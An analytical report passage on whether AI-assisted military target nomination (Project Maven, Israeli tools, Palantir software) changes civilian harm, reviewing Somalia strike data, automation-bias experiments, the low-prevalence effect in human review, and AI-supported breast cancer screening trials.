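Whether automated nomination has changed civilian harm also depends on the measure used. The error rate is the share of nominated targets that are false positives. The number of civilians killed per strike also includes neighbours and passers-by who die when the target was lawful. Total harm is the number of civilians killed in the whole campaign, and it can rise even if software lowers the error rate.

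### How fewer errors can go with more deaths

Suppose an air force strikes every target it nominates. Each strike kills one bystander on average, and each strike on a false positive also kills two people mistaken for fighters.

| Situation | Targets struck | False positives | Civilians killed per strike | Total civilians killed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts nominate | 100 | 10 (10%) | 1.2 | 120 |
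| Software nominates the same number | 100 | 5 (5%) | 1.1 | 110 |
| Software nominates five times as many | 500 | 25 (5%) | 1.1 | 550 |
| Five times as many, and commanders accept two bystander deaths per strike | 500 | 25 (5%) | 2.1 | 1,050 |

With five times as many targets, the air force would kill more than four times as many civilians in total, even though it had halved its error rate and each strike killed fewer civilians on average. The air force and its critics could therefore both support their case with accurate figures. Halving the error rate saves few lives here because most of the dead are bystanders at lawful targets. Total civilian deaths would rise if the number of strikes grew by more than about 9 percent.

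Total harm may be an unfair measure in some wars, because the extra strikes might replace artillery fire or end the war sooner. Showing this would require an estimate of how many people would have died without those strikes.

### Somalia before and after Maven

The closest thing to a before-and-after test comes from Somalia, where the United States has long bombed the Islamist group al-Shabaab. In November 2026, Airwars and The Intercept published a study of the campaign under two titles, *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) and *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*. The study divides the campaign at December 2017, when Maven's image-recognition software arrived at Baledogle airbase, according to the journalist Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. The strike and casualty figures come from Airwars' records, as summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths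 Rose, Airwars Data* (2026). The last row is deaths divided by strikes.

| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |
| Civilians killed per strike (minimum) | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Most of the rise in civilian deaths came from the increase in strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the increase in strikes accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths and the higher rate accounts for the other 19. Finding more targets faster was one of Maven's aims, so one would expect the number of strikes to grow if the software worked.

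The evidence that individual strikes became more dangerous is weak. If the true share of harmful strikes had stayed the same, chance alone would roughly a quarter of the time produce a gap as wide as the one between 1 in 7 and 1 in 5. Deaths per strike are even less stable, because one very deadly strike can dominate the average. The Pentagon has acknowledged killing more than 140 civilians in two strikes in Yemen in 2025, according to Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026). One strike that killed 70 people would have almost doubled the later Somali average.

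The rules also changed shortly before Maven arrived. In March 2017 President Trump declared parts of Somalia an area of "active hostilities". Until then, US forces had needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilian would be harmed. For most of the Obama years, they also could not strike suspected al-Shabaab members unless those people threatened the United States. According to The Nation's *Inside the Secretive US Air Campaign In Somalia*, the new directive let US Africa Command (AFRICOM) kill anyone it judged to be a member, with less coordination between agencies before strikes. Lower-ranking officers could also approve strikes, and the military relied more on private contractors.

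Brian Castner of Amnesty International told Democracy Now! that the new directive had made "a huge difference" to civilian casualties. In The Continent's *A US drone killed a Somali mother and her daughter*, an analyst who had worked on the strikes described "almost no quality control on the vetting" and said that analysts had to meet fewer conditions before a strike in Somalia than in Afghanistan. That would have led to more mistakes even without Maven.

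Because the directive came nine months before Maven, the "before" period includes strikes under both strict and loose rules. Amnesty alleged that two strikes in October and November 2017, after the rules changed but before the software arrived, killed five civilians. An official called Amnesty's conclusions "incorrect", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AFRICOM Pushes Back Against Claims of Civilian Casualties*. A comparison starting in April 2017 would be fairer because the same rules applied throughout, but it would include only about eight months of strikes before Maven.

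It's often unclear who carried out a strike in Somalia, since other forces bomb there too. A critique of Airwars' Somalia data in Hiiraan Online argued that its broad criteria help expose covert American strikes but can also lead to other forces' strikes being attributed to the United States. The study seems to use a broad definition, because its minimum for four years is 104 deaths, whereas Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* gives a minimum of 91 for nearly nineteen years of "declared or likely" American actions. The 104 probably includes deaths in strikes with weaker evidence of American involvement. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism gathered much of the data from before 2019, so the people recording the strikes changed partway through the second period.

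The official figures are also a poor guide. By February 2020 AFRICOM had acknowledged only two civilian casualties in more than a decade, although its internal documents listed reports of at least 18 civilians killed or wounded in the first half of 2019, according to The Intercept (2020).

Civilian deaths and injuries in Somalia then fell sharply in 2020, according to an Airwars report summarised in Garowe Online's *Under Trump, US military Ops in Somalia caused mass civilian deaths*. If Maven was still in use there, something other than the software can greatly change the number of casualties.

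Shabibi finds no evidence that Maven reduced harm in Somalia. That is fair, but there is also little evidence that Maven made individual strikes worse, and looser rules could have hidden an improvement. Shabibi concedes that attributing civilian harm to AI across enough cases is "nigh impossible" because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it.

Shabibi also describes one strike in which the software's role is clearer. During the 2019 raid on the ISIS leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Barisha, Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Barakat, a farm worker, told the American broadcaster NPR that he and two friends were driving home from an olive press. The friends died and Barakat lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim of harm and never released the results of a second review.

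According to Manson's book, the detection accuracy of Maven's first models was below 30 percent in unfamiliar terrain, and at times below 10 percent. But at Barisha the software correctly detected a vehicle. If Barakat's account is true, the mistake was about who was inside, and a more accurate detector would have found the same vehicle.

### The death of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi

On the night of 2 February 2024, American aircraft struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria after a drone attack killed three Americans at a base in Jordan. Later that month Schuyler Moore, Central Command's chief technology officer, told Bloomberg that Maven's image recognition had helped identify the targets. This was apparently the first time the US military had publicly linked the software to particular strikes.

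One missile hit a parked car in al-Qaim, a town in western Iraq. Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student, had stepped outside after hearing the noise and was standing a few metres away. His brother Anmar identified his remains. Local reports said the night's strikes killed up to three civilians and up to five medical workers from a state-backed militia.

The military was slow to settle on a civilian death toll. In late 2024 it said the strike had "more likely than not" killed two civilians, according to The Independent's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes* (2026). In July 2025 the Pentagon confirmed the death of one man. By then a US Air Force general had signed a two-line letter of condolence to the family, who say they received no compensation.

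When reporters asked whether AI had contributed to the mistake, Central Command first said there was "no indication that AI was used at any point", according to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026). It then said it had "no way of knowing" whether the strike was one of the 85 that Moore had described. Both statements could be true if investigators found no mention of AI because nobody had recorded its use. Airwars has read hundreds of the military's casualty assessments and says none has examined the technology used in choosing the target. Jessica Dorsey, a law professor at Utrecht University, told The Independent that Central Command's answer implies the military can't trace the information that led to a strike.

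Central Command also said it had found no errors in the vetting or the collateral damage estimate. If that is right, and the car was the intended target, al-Rawi would count as one of the bystanders in the table above and not towards the error rate. One admitted death among more than 85 targets does not show whether Maven made the night safer or more dangerous, because there is no comparable night without Maven.

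### The case that software protects civilians

The Israeli military told the Associated Press, in a statement published by the Daily Herald, that its tools "make more targets faster, but not at the expense of accuracy", and had often helped to minimise civilian casualties. It also told the Washington Post that the tools had, if anything, "minimized collateral damage and raised the accuracy of the human-led process", as The Jerusalem Post reported.

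The claim that automated tools make targeting more accurate is plausible, since an analyst who can see more of the available intelligence should notice more mistakes and know better who is in a building. But the military gave no error rates or casualty comparisons, and it declined to answer the Associated Press's detailed questions about its use of commercial AI. Even if the claim is true, producing "more targets faster" can still increase total harm.

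An expert interviewed by the Washington Post and quoted in the NZ Herald argued that Israel killed more people because it combined this speed with a greater tolerance for civilian deaths. According to an earlier RUSI analysis, Israel anticipated and accepted most of the civilian harm from its air strikes. If so, better software would have prevented little of that harm, because an accurate forecast that fifteen civilians are at home protects them only if the commander's limit on civilian deaths is below fifteen.

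American advocates point to tools designed to find civilians. *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, describes some of them. Palantir's Collateral Concern Check searches the area around a proposed target for schools, hospitals and homes. It always uses the no-strike list, and the user can add other data and choose how far to search. Palantir's engineers acknowledge that the no-strike list can be out of date, and suggest adding phone locations, social media and reports from aid groups. Another Palantir program can scan such material for signs of civilians, which the user then confirms or rejects.

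Such tools address a weakness, since failure to notice civilians did more harm than mistaken identity at the sites reporters visited in the war against ISIS. Lauren Spink of the Center for Civilians in Conflict, which campaigns to reduce civilian casualties, thinks AI could help armed forces improve their record on civilian harm, but sees a tension between its speed and the need to check thoroughly who is nearby.

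The same feature can increase the number of strikes. David Deptula, the retired general who criticised the slow approvals in the ISIS war, told the magazine that planners in 2015 could wait more than 45 days for approval because they had to be certain that strikes on some targets would harm no civilians. A tool that gives commanders this assurance sooner lets them approve more targets. Deptula supports such tools for smaller wars but says he would not use them in a war with China, where he expects thousands or tens of thousands of targets a day, many of them far from civilians.

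The magazine's evidence is a demonstration at a trade exhibition, which showed that the software can find a school in a data set but not how often commanders have cancelled a strike as a result. Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that its technology is critical to protecting civilians, and TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) describes civilian protection as a focus of the company's message to Washington. Neither Palantir nor the Pentagon has so far published casualty figures to support the company's claim.

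### What a fair comparison would need

Any comparison of strikes with and without the software has to allow for at least four other influences:

- Rules of engagement. Commanders may accept more bystander deaths, or define more people as targets, in the same months that the software arrives.
- Type of fighting. A strike on a flat in Gaza puts more people at risk than one on a vehicle on an empty road, and ground offensives bring urgent requests for air support.
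- Weapons. A small guided bomb may kill only the person in the car where a large one kills the whole street, whoever nominated the target.
- Reporting. Recorded deaths can rise because more investigators are looking, or fall because survivors have no phone signal or fear reprisals.

The US has carried out far more strikes in Iran than in Somalia, but the Iran strikes lack an obvious comparison group. Maven supported almost all of the about 13,500 US strikes there, according to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (Hudson, 2026). But people had nominated many of those targets years earlier. If the files record where each nomination came from, researchers could compare the older human nominations with the software's for similar kinds of site.

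To tell whether automated nomination has changed civilian harm, researchers would need to know how many automated and human nominations reviewers rejected and why, how many targets of each kind were found after the strike to be mistakes, and how predicted civilian deaths compared with actual ones. Rejection rates alone would not be enough, because a low rate could reflect either accurate nominations or careless review. With reliable post-strike checks on about 430 targets of each kind, a standard statistical test would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 10 and 5 percent.

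The military could probably label the nominations. The then director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which has run Project Maven's image recognition, said in 2025 that the agency already puts a standard notice on AI-generated intelligence products. The cuts to the Pentagon's civilian harm staff have made the results harder to check. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, says the Pentagon has also sharply reduced its weapons testing. *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that AFRICOM stopped publishing casualty estimates and civilian harm assessments in 2025. AFRICOM's own figures therefore can't be used to repeat the Somalia comparison for 2026.

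Congress still requires the Pentagon to report on civilian casualties, and the deaths in Yemen became public through one of those reports. If the Pentagon also listed how each target was nominated, including those where no civilian died, outsiders could begin to compare civilian harm across nomination methods.

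## How well people check a machine's recommendations

Psychologists can measure how often people notice a machine's mistakes by running experiments in which the psychologists decide when the machine is wrong. Comparing casualties would not show how much human review helped, because a low number of mistaken strikes could come from careful reviewers or from good software.

### What changes when the machine proposes first

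An analyst who sees only satellite pictures of a grain warehouse has to work out what the building is. If the pictures arrive labeled "rocket storage, 91 percent", the analyst starts from that answer and looks for a reason to change it. Psychologists call this anchoring. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) had people judge defendants in simulated criminal cases with help from a supposed AI system. Wrong advice reduced their accuracy more when they saw it before making their own judgment.

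The label also draws reviewers' attention to evidence that fits it. If the label is "rocket storage", covered lorries arriving after dark look like support for it, although grain lorries have covers too. Agreement can feel like confirmation even when it contains no information. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) found in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* that when a robot agreed with people and they kept their answer, they became 16 points more confident on a 100-point scale, even though the robot was agreeing at random.

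Finally, rejecting a proposal usually takes more work than accepting it, as it did for the hurried patent examiners. Most laboratory tasks make both answers equally easy, so they provide little evidence of how this extra work affects decisions. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Saying "AI"* that the way software displays a recommendation can also lead people to take it for granted, but they report no experiment testing this.

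### Random advice on a simulated drone strike

Holbrook and colleagues ran their experiment twice, with 135 people in a laboratory and 423 online. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight greyscale images, each marked with an enemy or civilian symbol, for 0.65 seconds apiece. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say which symbol it had carried. After the robot gave its assessment, participants could change their answer, and they then chose whether to fire a missile.

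Although the robot had told people that it could make mistakes, they reversed their answer 58 percent of the time when it disagreed with them in the first experiment and 67 percent in the second. In those rounds, their accuracy fell from 72 to 54 percent in the first experiment and from 65 to 41 percent in the second. The robot disagreed at random, and people's initial answers were usually right, so it was usually wrong when it contradicted them.

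Some of this deference was reasonable, because nobody had told the participants that the advice was random and they could not look at the marked image again. Those who changed their answers had also been less sure of them at first (49 out of 100 on average, against 66 for those who kept theirs). A real analyst can reopen the imagery or call another office. Holbrook and colleagues say that their task does not resemble real military procedures, so the experiment is better evidence of how people defer when they can't check a recommendation than of how well they check one.

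### Friend or foe in nine countries

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries: Britain, France, Sweden, Russia, China, Japan, South Korea, Australia and the United States. Participants had to say whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's by comparing its features with a guide. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten real rounds, with 10 or 7 seconds for each and part of the aircraft hidden.

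After giving a first answer, most participants received a recommendation and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the recommendation came from an AI or a human analyst, whether that adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing, and whether the advice was correct. Participants in a control condition received no advice. People changed their answer in 23 percent of the rounds with advice.

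People with the least knowledge and experience of AI switched to the AI's answer in about 20 percent of rounds. The rate was 25 percent among people with a moderate background and 16 percent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that complete beginners are wary of AI, people who know a little trust it too much, and people who know a lot judge it better.

The curve alone does not establish this, because switching is a mistake only when the advice is wrong. Someone who rarely switches may be discerning or just stubborn. But in the same survey, among people who had done badly in practice, the share of switches that corrected a mistake rather than introducing one rose from about half to nearly 70 percent as their AI background increased.

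The other effects were mostly small. People given AI advice switched their answers about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds, and 1.7 points more often when the AI was described as well tested. Those who got every practice round right switched to the AI's advice 18 percent of the time, compared with more than 25 percent for those who got none right.

### West Point cadets and the public

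Three years after that survey, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026) gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with the 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger. The main comparison uses only the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to answer correctly.

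| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Rounds compared | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong AI advice (share of all rounds compared) | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Did not switch to correct AI advice (share of all rounds compared) | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Estimated chance of following AI advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The cadets were less than half as likely to make a mistake by following the AI. The 3.9 and 9.0 percent figures understate the problem because they are shares of all rounds, including those in which the AI was right. The last row is a better guide to how often people accept a bad recommendation, because it comes from a statistical model of the rounds with wrong advice.

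Kahn and colleagues treat the 44 and 45 percent as algorithm aversion, the tendency to distrust software that deserves more trust, and conclude that it was far more common than automation bias in both groups. These figures probably overstate algorithm aversion by a lot. Kahn and colleagues describe the comparison as limited to advice that contradicted the cadet's first answer, but it seems to include rounds in which the advice matched that answer. The cadets did 1,180 easy rounds in total and received AI advice in 44 percent of them, or about 520, and the comparison includes 516. If matching advice was included, a cadet who was right, received the same answer from the AI and changed nothing would count as having rejected correct advice.

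People sometimes trust a machine too little, which can be just as deadly as trusting it too much. When the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, its Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew overrode it, according to Kahn and colleagues. Excessive trust, by contrast, contributed to two accidents in 2003 in which American Patriot missile batteries killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn attribute these accidents partly to faulty automatic identification and partly to an established practice of leaving the system on its automated settings.

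It's unclear why the cadets did better. They scored much higher in practice, where the public barely beat chance, and they knew more about AI. But neither practice scores nor AI background predicted who would follow wrong advice, and the gap remained after controlling for both. Military training, motivation or the three years between the surveys may explain it. The test also measures only how often people follow a wrong recommendation, not how often they overlook a problem because the software raised no alert, which is what officials suspected happened at Minab.

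Cadets changed their answers more readily when the question had no correct answer to look up. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) had 62 US military cadets work with a robot or a human adviser for three months, then asked how they would trade soldiers' lives against civilians'. When the adviser recommended the option with the fewest total deaths, which sacrificed all the civilians, 30 cadets (48 percent) moved their answers towards it. The robot and the human were about equally persuasive. Advice to protect civilians then moved 28 of those 30 again, and about half of the 30 ended where they had started. No group answered twice without advice, so some cadets might have changed their answers anyway. Still, weighing civilian lives is part of validation, and a reviewer who hears only one recommendation may accept it because they hear no alternative.

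### Why rare errors are easy to miss

If one nomination in ten is a false positive, reviewers will find nothing wrong with most files and will come to expect this. Research on visual search suggests that this expectation makes them more likely to miss the errors. In a 2005 experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, people looked for an object that appeared in either 50 percent or 1 percent of images. According to *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation*, they found it about 93 percent of the time when it was common and 70 percent when it was rare, a drop that researchers call the low-prevalence effect.

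Professionals also miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 breast scans with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal work over nine months. Six radiologists later read the same 100 scans as one set, so half of the scans showed cancer. Radiologists missed a much larger share of the cancers during normal work than in the later reading.

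*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to find out why people miss more targets when targets are rare. People demanded more evidence before answering "present", but they did not get reliably worse at telling images with a target from those without one. The average shift in how much evidence they demanded was very large, at 1.8 standard deviations. Small studies reported bigger shifts than large ones, so the true figure may be lower. Neither expertise nor time limits made a reliable difference.

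Reviewing a target folder differs from searching a picture for a hidden object, and reviewers of targets rarely learn whether they were right. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people heard the correct answer after every image. In some sorting tasks without such feedback, people do the reverse and put more borderline cases in a category as it becomes rarer. A reviewer who never hears about mistakes could therefore become stricter instead of laxer. Nobody seems to have tested this with target folders.

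More reviewers do not necessarily solve the problem. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, reanalysed an experiment in which students sorted pictures of blood cells. When 10 percent of the cells were cancerous, which matches the error rate that officers reported for Lavender, individual students missed 51 percent of them. A majority vote of seven students appeared to miss even more. If each of three reviewers catches an error with probability p, and their mistakes are independent, a majority catches it with probability

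p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

A majority vote of three people catches more errors than one person only when each person catches more than half of them. At 49 percent each, the majority catches slightly fewer. Under the same assumptions, if any single objection stopped the target, the three would catch about 87 percent of errors, but they would also stop more genuine targets.

The low-prevalence effect also reduces the benefit of better software. Suppose the false-positive share of 1,000 nominations falls from 10 to 2 percent, and reviewers, who now see fewer mistakes, catch 60 percent of them instead of 80. Wrongful approvals would fall from 20 to 8, rather than to the 4 expected if reviewers still caught 80 percent. These catch rates are hypothetical, but a review cited by Kahn and colleagues found more automation bias when software was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied.

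### Time pressure and fatigue

Some of the clearest recent evidence on time pressure comes from an experiment in which pathology practitioners estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, first on their own and then with AI advice, with and without a time limit. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024), *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024) and *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) all seem to describe this one experiment, with 28 participants and 560 AI-assisted estimates, so they are not three independent confirmations.

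*Stuck on Suggestions* found that time pressure slightly increased reliance on the AI, from 0.48 to 0.54 on a scale where 0 means ignoring its figure and 1 means adopting it. A practitioner whose own estimate was 20 percent, and who saw the AI suggest 40, would settle on about 31 percent under time pressure instead of 30. Confidence hardly changed (3.63 out of 5 with the time limit and 3.65 without), so people in a hurry may not notice that they are relying more on the AI.

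The AI made the estimates more accurate overall, and time pressure had no statistically significant effect on accuracy. Relying more on good software when time is short can be sensible. It becomes dangerous if the software is worse than the reviewer believes, or if the reviewer's job is to catch its mistakes.

The classic evidence on fatigue comes from the 1940s, when the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock hand for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more of the jumps after the first half hour. A reviewer looking for rare errors has a similar job, often for far longer, but reading a varied file is less monotonous than watching a clock. None of the military experiments above measured how catch rates change over a twelve-hour shift or a seven-day week.

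### Whether explanations and training help

According to research that Kahn and colleagues summarise, a system's explanations of its recommendations can make misplaced trust more likely if they are too simple or too demanding, especially among people who know little about AI. The methods that work best get people to verify the output themselves. In Airwars' fictional scenario, the explanation for Christo's score was a text message, which the analyst needed a translator to check.

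One way to make people think first is to withhold the recommendation until they have made their own assessment. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* reports face-matching experiments in which performance dropped steeply when the AI was wrong, and cites preliminary evidence that deciding first reduces this problem. Holbrook and colleagues cite an experiment on planning healthy meals in which methods that make people think first reduced overtrust. But their own participants also answered before the robot spoke, and most still deferred to it. Deciding first probably helps more when reviewers can recheck the evidence after a disagreement.

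Warnings about the machine's reliability have mixed effects. Holbrook's robot told people that it could err and still persuaded most of them. The West Point cadets paid more attention to reliability, and switched nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing (8.5 against 4.6 percent). Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of good judgment. The cadets' response was reasonable, but the "well-tested" adviser was right no more often than the other, so they would presumably have responded the same way to an undeserved assurance.

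The evidence on training is mostly indirect. Horowitz and Kahn's nine-country survey suggests that a short introduction to AI could make wary people overconfident, though the survey compared different people and did not train anyone. More experienced pathologists relied less on the AI. But experience does not seem to protect against the low-prevalence effect, the tendency to miss things that rarely appear, so people may need practice at finding rare mistakes as well as training in how AI works.

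### Telling review from rubber-stamping

The easiest figure to collect is the rejection rate, the share of nominations that reviewers turn down. It can't separate a good reviewer from a bad one unless the quality of the nominations is known. In this invented example, neither unit rejects any genuine targets:

| | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|
| Nominations | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| False positives among them | 20 | 180 |
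| Catch rate | 90% | 10% |
| Targets rejected | 18 | 18 |
| False positives approved | 2 | 162 |

The rejection rate alone does not measure how well reviewers check nominations. Two units could both reject 1.8 percent of nominations even if one has good software and careful reviewers, while the other has poor software and reviewers who approve almost everything. A higher rate would not necessarily mean better review, because reviewers may be rejecting genuine targets.

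The time a reviewer spends on each file is informative mainly when it is very short. The 20 seconds that one Israeli officer described is too short to trace who uses a phone. But some obvious cases need little time, and a reviewer can spend an hour rereading the same wrong database entry. Recording which evidence the reviewer opened also helps. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) measures the effort of AI reviewers by counting how often they look up lines in companies' accounts while checking short financial briefs, some of which contain one deliberately wrong figure. A targeting system could similarly log whether an analyst had opened a recent image or only the summary page. The log would indicate effort, but not whether the analyst noticed anything.

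A supervisor can measure the share of errors that reviewers catch by adding folders with known mistakes to the ordinary queue and counting how many they reject. The overall rejection rate alone doesn't show how many errors reviewers miss. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports that in a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues, doctors reviewing AI-written messages to patients caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors. They missed omissions about as often as factual errors.

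*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system already used in airports, which projects fake guns and explosives into X-ray images of real luggage. Screeners who spot one learn at once that it was a test, and those whose monthly results fall below a standard must take more training.

For targeting, the planted mistakes would have to resemble real ones, such as a phone that a fighter gave to his brother or a school that an old database lists as a barracks. Supervisors would also have to plant files on known genuine targets, because a reviewer who rejects everything has a perfect catch rate. They would need enough cases to measure the catch rate precisely, since a unit that catches 40 of 50 planted errors could plausibly have a true rate from about 69 to 91 percent.

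Planted errors may also make reviewers more alert by making mistakes less rare. Becker and colleagues mixed 50 planted cases into 250 ordinary ones and found that people detected more of the rare objects in the ordinary images, without more false alarms. The benefit was largely limited to objects that resembled the planted ones. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, however, an earlier version that used bursts of common targets also increased false alarms. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, planted cases did not improve detection over having two people screen each image. The evidence is therefore stronger for using planted errors to measure reviewers' performance than to improve it.

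Planting false targets would add little work. If a command with 1,000 nominations a day planted 20 more, and each took an hour to vet, the extra work would occupy fewer than two of its 100 analysts on twelve-hour shifts. The main danger is that a false target could be approved and then struck. To prevent this, the software would have to withdraw each planted folder as soon as a reviewer approved it, before anyone could assign a weapon.

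## Medical screening: sharing the reading between people and software

Breast cancer screening programmes, like busy targeting staffs, have too many files and too few people qualified to read them. Radiologists check mammograms (breast X-rays) from women without symptoms, and only about six women in every 1,000 turn out to have cancer. Screening is probably the best-measured case of reducing human review, because researchers have tested whether software can take over part of this work and, in the best studies, followed the women for years afterwards.

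### Two readers and a meeting

European programmes normally use double reading, in which two radiologists examine every mammogram. In Germany the two work independently. If either finds a scan suspicious, they discuss it with at least one head radiologist and decide together whether to recall the woman for further tests. This meeting is a form of arbitration, which settles cases where readers disagree. In some other countries a third radiologist may settle these cases alone.

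*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) analysed results for 461,818 women in the German programme. For every 1,000 women, about 118 scans went to a meeting. Doctors recalled 42 women for tests such as ultrasound, took tissue samples from 10 and found cancer in 6. Because either reader can send a scan to the meeting, the second can catch a cancer that the first missed. But double reading takes twice the work, nearly all of it on scans with nothing wrong.

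### Sweden's trial of fewer readings

The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether software could pick out the scans that need a second reader (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*). Researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to AI-supported reading. In the AI group, a program gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, which made up about 7 percent of the total.

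On scans scoring 8 or more, the program also marked suspicious spots, but radiologists were told to finish their own reading before switching the marks on. They could see the risk score from the start. Hernström and colleagues wanted them to expect cancer in the high-scoring scans, where it was more common, and so overlook less of it. The sixteen radiologists rolled a die before each session to decide which group's scans to read, so the same people read scans from both groups.

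| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Consensus meetings | 2,023 | 1,958 |
| Women recalled for tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False positives (women recalled who did not have cancer) | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found between screenings | 82 | 93 |

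The AI group needed 44 percent fewer readings, and its radiologists found 29 percent more cancers with almost no extra false positives. Hernström and colleagues counted readings rather than minutes, so the working time saved may differ from 44 percent.

The last row is the better test of safety. A woman whose cancer the radiologist overlooks goes home with a normal result and may find a lump months later. The researchers therefore followed the women for two years and counted the cancers that doctors diagnosed between screenings. They had decided beforehand that the rate in the AI group could be at most 20 percent higher than in the other group. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports that the rate was 12 percent lower, with a 95 percent confidence interval from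 35 percent lower to 18 percent higher. The new method passed narrowly, because the top of that interval was just under the 20 percent limit. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* describes the result as fewer missed cancers. The AI group did have 11 fewer, but chance could easily explain a difference of that size.

Radiologists in the AI group found 76 more cancers at screening, but only 11 fewer cancers appeared in the next two years. Most of the extra cancers would probably have stayed hidden for longer than that, and some might never have caused harm. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the lowest-grade early cancers, which doctors are most likely to treat needlessly. The extra detection was therefore probably useful, but nobody yet knows how many lives it will save.

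MASAI tested the scores, the marks and the single reading together, so it doesn't show that one radiologist without software is as good as two. The radiologists often overruled the program. They were instructed to recall every woman in the riskiest 1 percent unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they recalled only 39 percent of those women.

Dividing the work differently can move a backlog to another stage instead of shortening it. *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading* simulated replacing the second reader with software in 275,900 past cases. The human workload would have fallen by 30 to 45 percent, but the share of cases going to arbitration would have risen from 3.3 to 12.3 percent. If arbitrators are the scarcest staff, their backlog may grow, as the lawyers' did in the targeting example.

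### Nearly half a million women in Germany

The German study, PRAIM, was larger than MASAI and closer to everyday practice, but two radiologists still read every scan. From July 2021 to February 2023, 119 radiologists at 12 sites could choose whether to use an AI program from the company Vara. The program labelled the least suspicious scans, 57 percent of the total, as normal. If a radiologist judged a scan normal that the program had rated among the most suspicious, the program showed an alert with the suspicious area marked, and the radiologist had to reconsider.

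After statistical adjustment, Eisemann and colleagues found that screening with AI detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.7 without it, and led to slightly fewer recalls. The program's alert came up on 2,233 scans. Radiologists changed their assessment of 1,077 of them, and 204 of those women had cancer. Radiologists also found 20 cancers in scans that the program had labelled normal.

PRAIM's results depend heavily on a statistical adjustment. Some radiologists read the scans labelled normal in Vara's viewer and then switched to their usual software for the harder ones, so the two groups were not alike. Eisemann and colleagues had to change their analysis plan to correct for this. Before the correction, the AI group had 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women against 6.0 in the other group, and 44.5 recalls per 1,000 against 38.4. The advantage in recalls appears only after the correction.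 The result held up under several other methods of analysis, but MASAI's random assignment makes it the stronger evidence. Some of the PRAIM researchers also worked for Vara.

Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on scans labelled normal, 30 seconds on unlabelled scans and 99 seconds on scans the program flagged as highly suspicious. Sixteen seconds is less than the 20 that an Israeli officer said he spent on each suspected junior militant, so a very short check isn't always careless. But the radiologist has most of the relevant evidence in four images, which a colleague also reads, whereas the officer checked only the target's sex.

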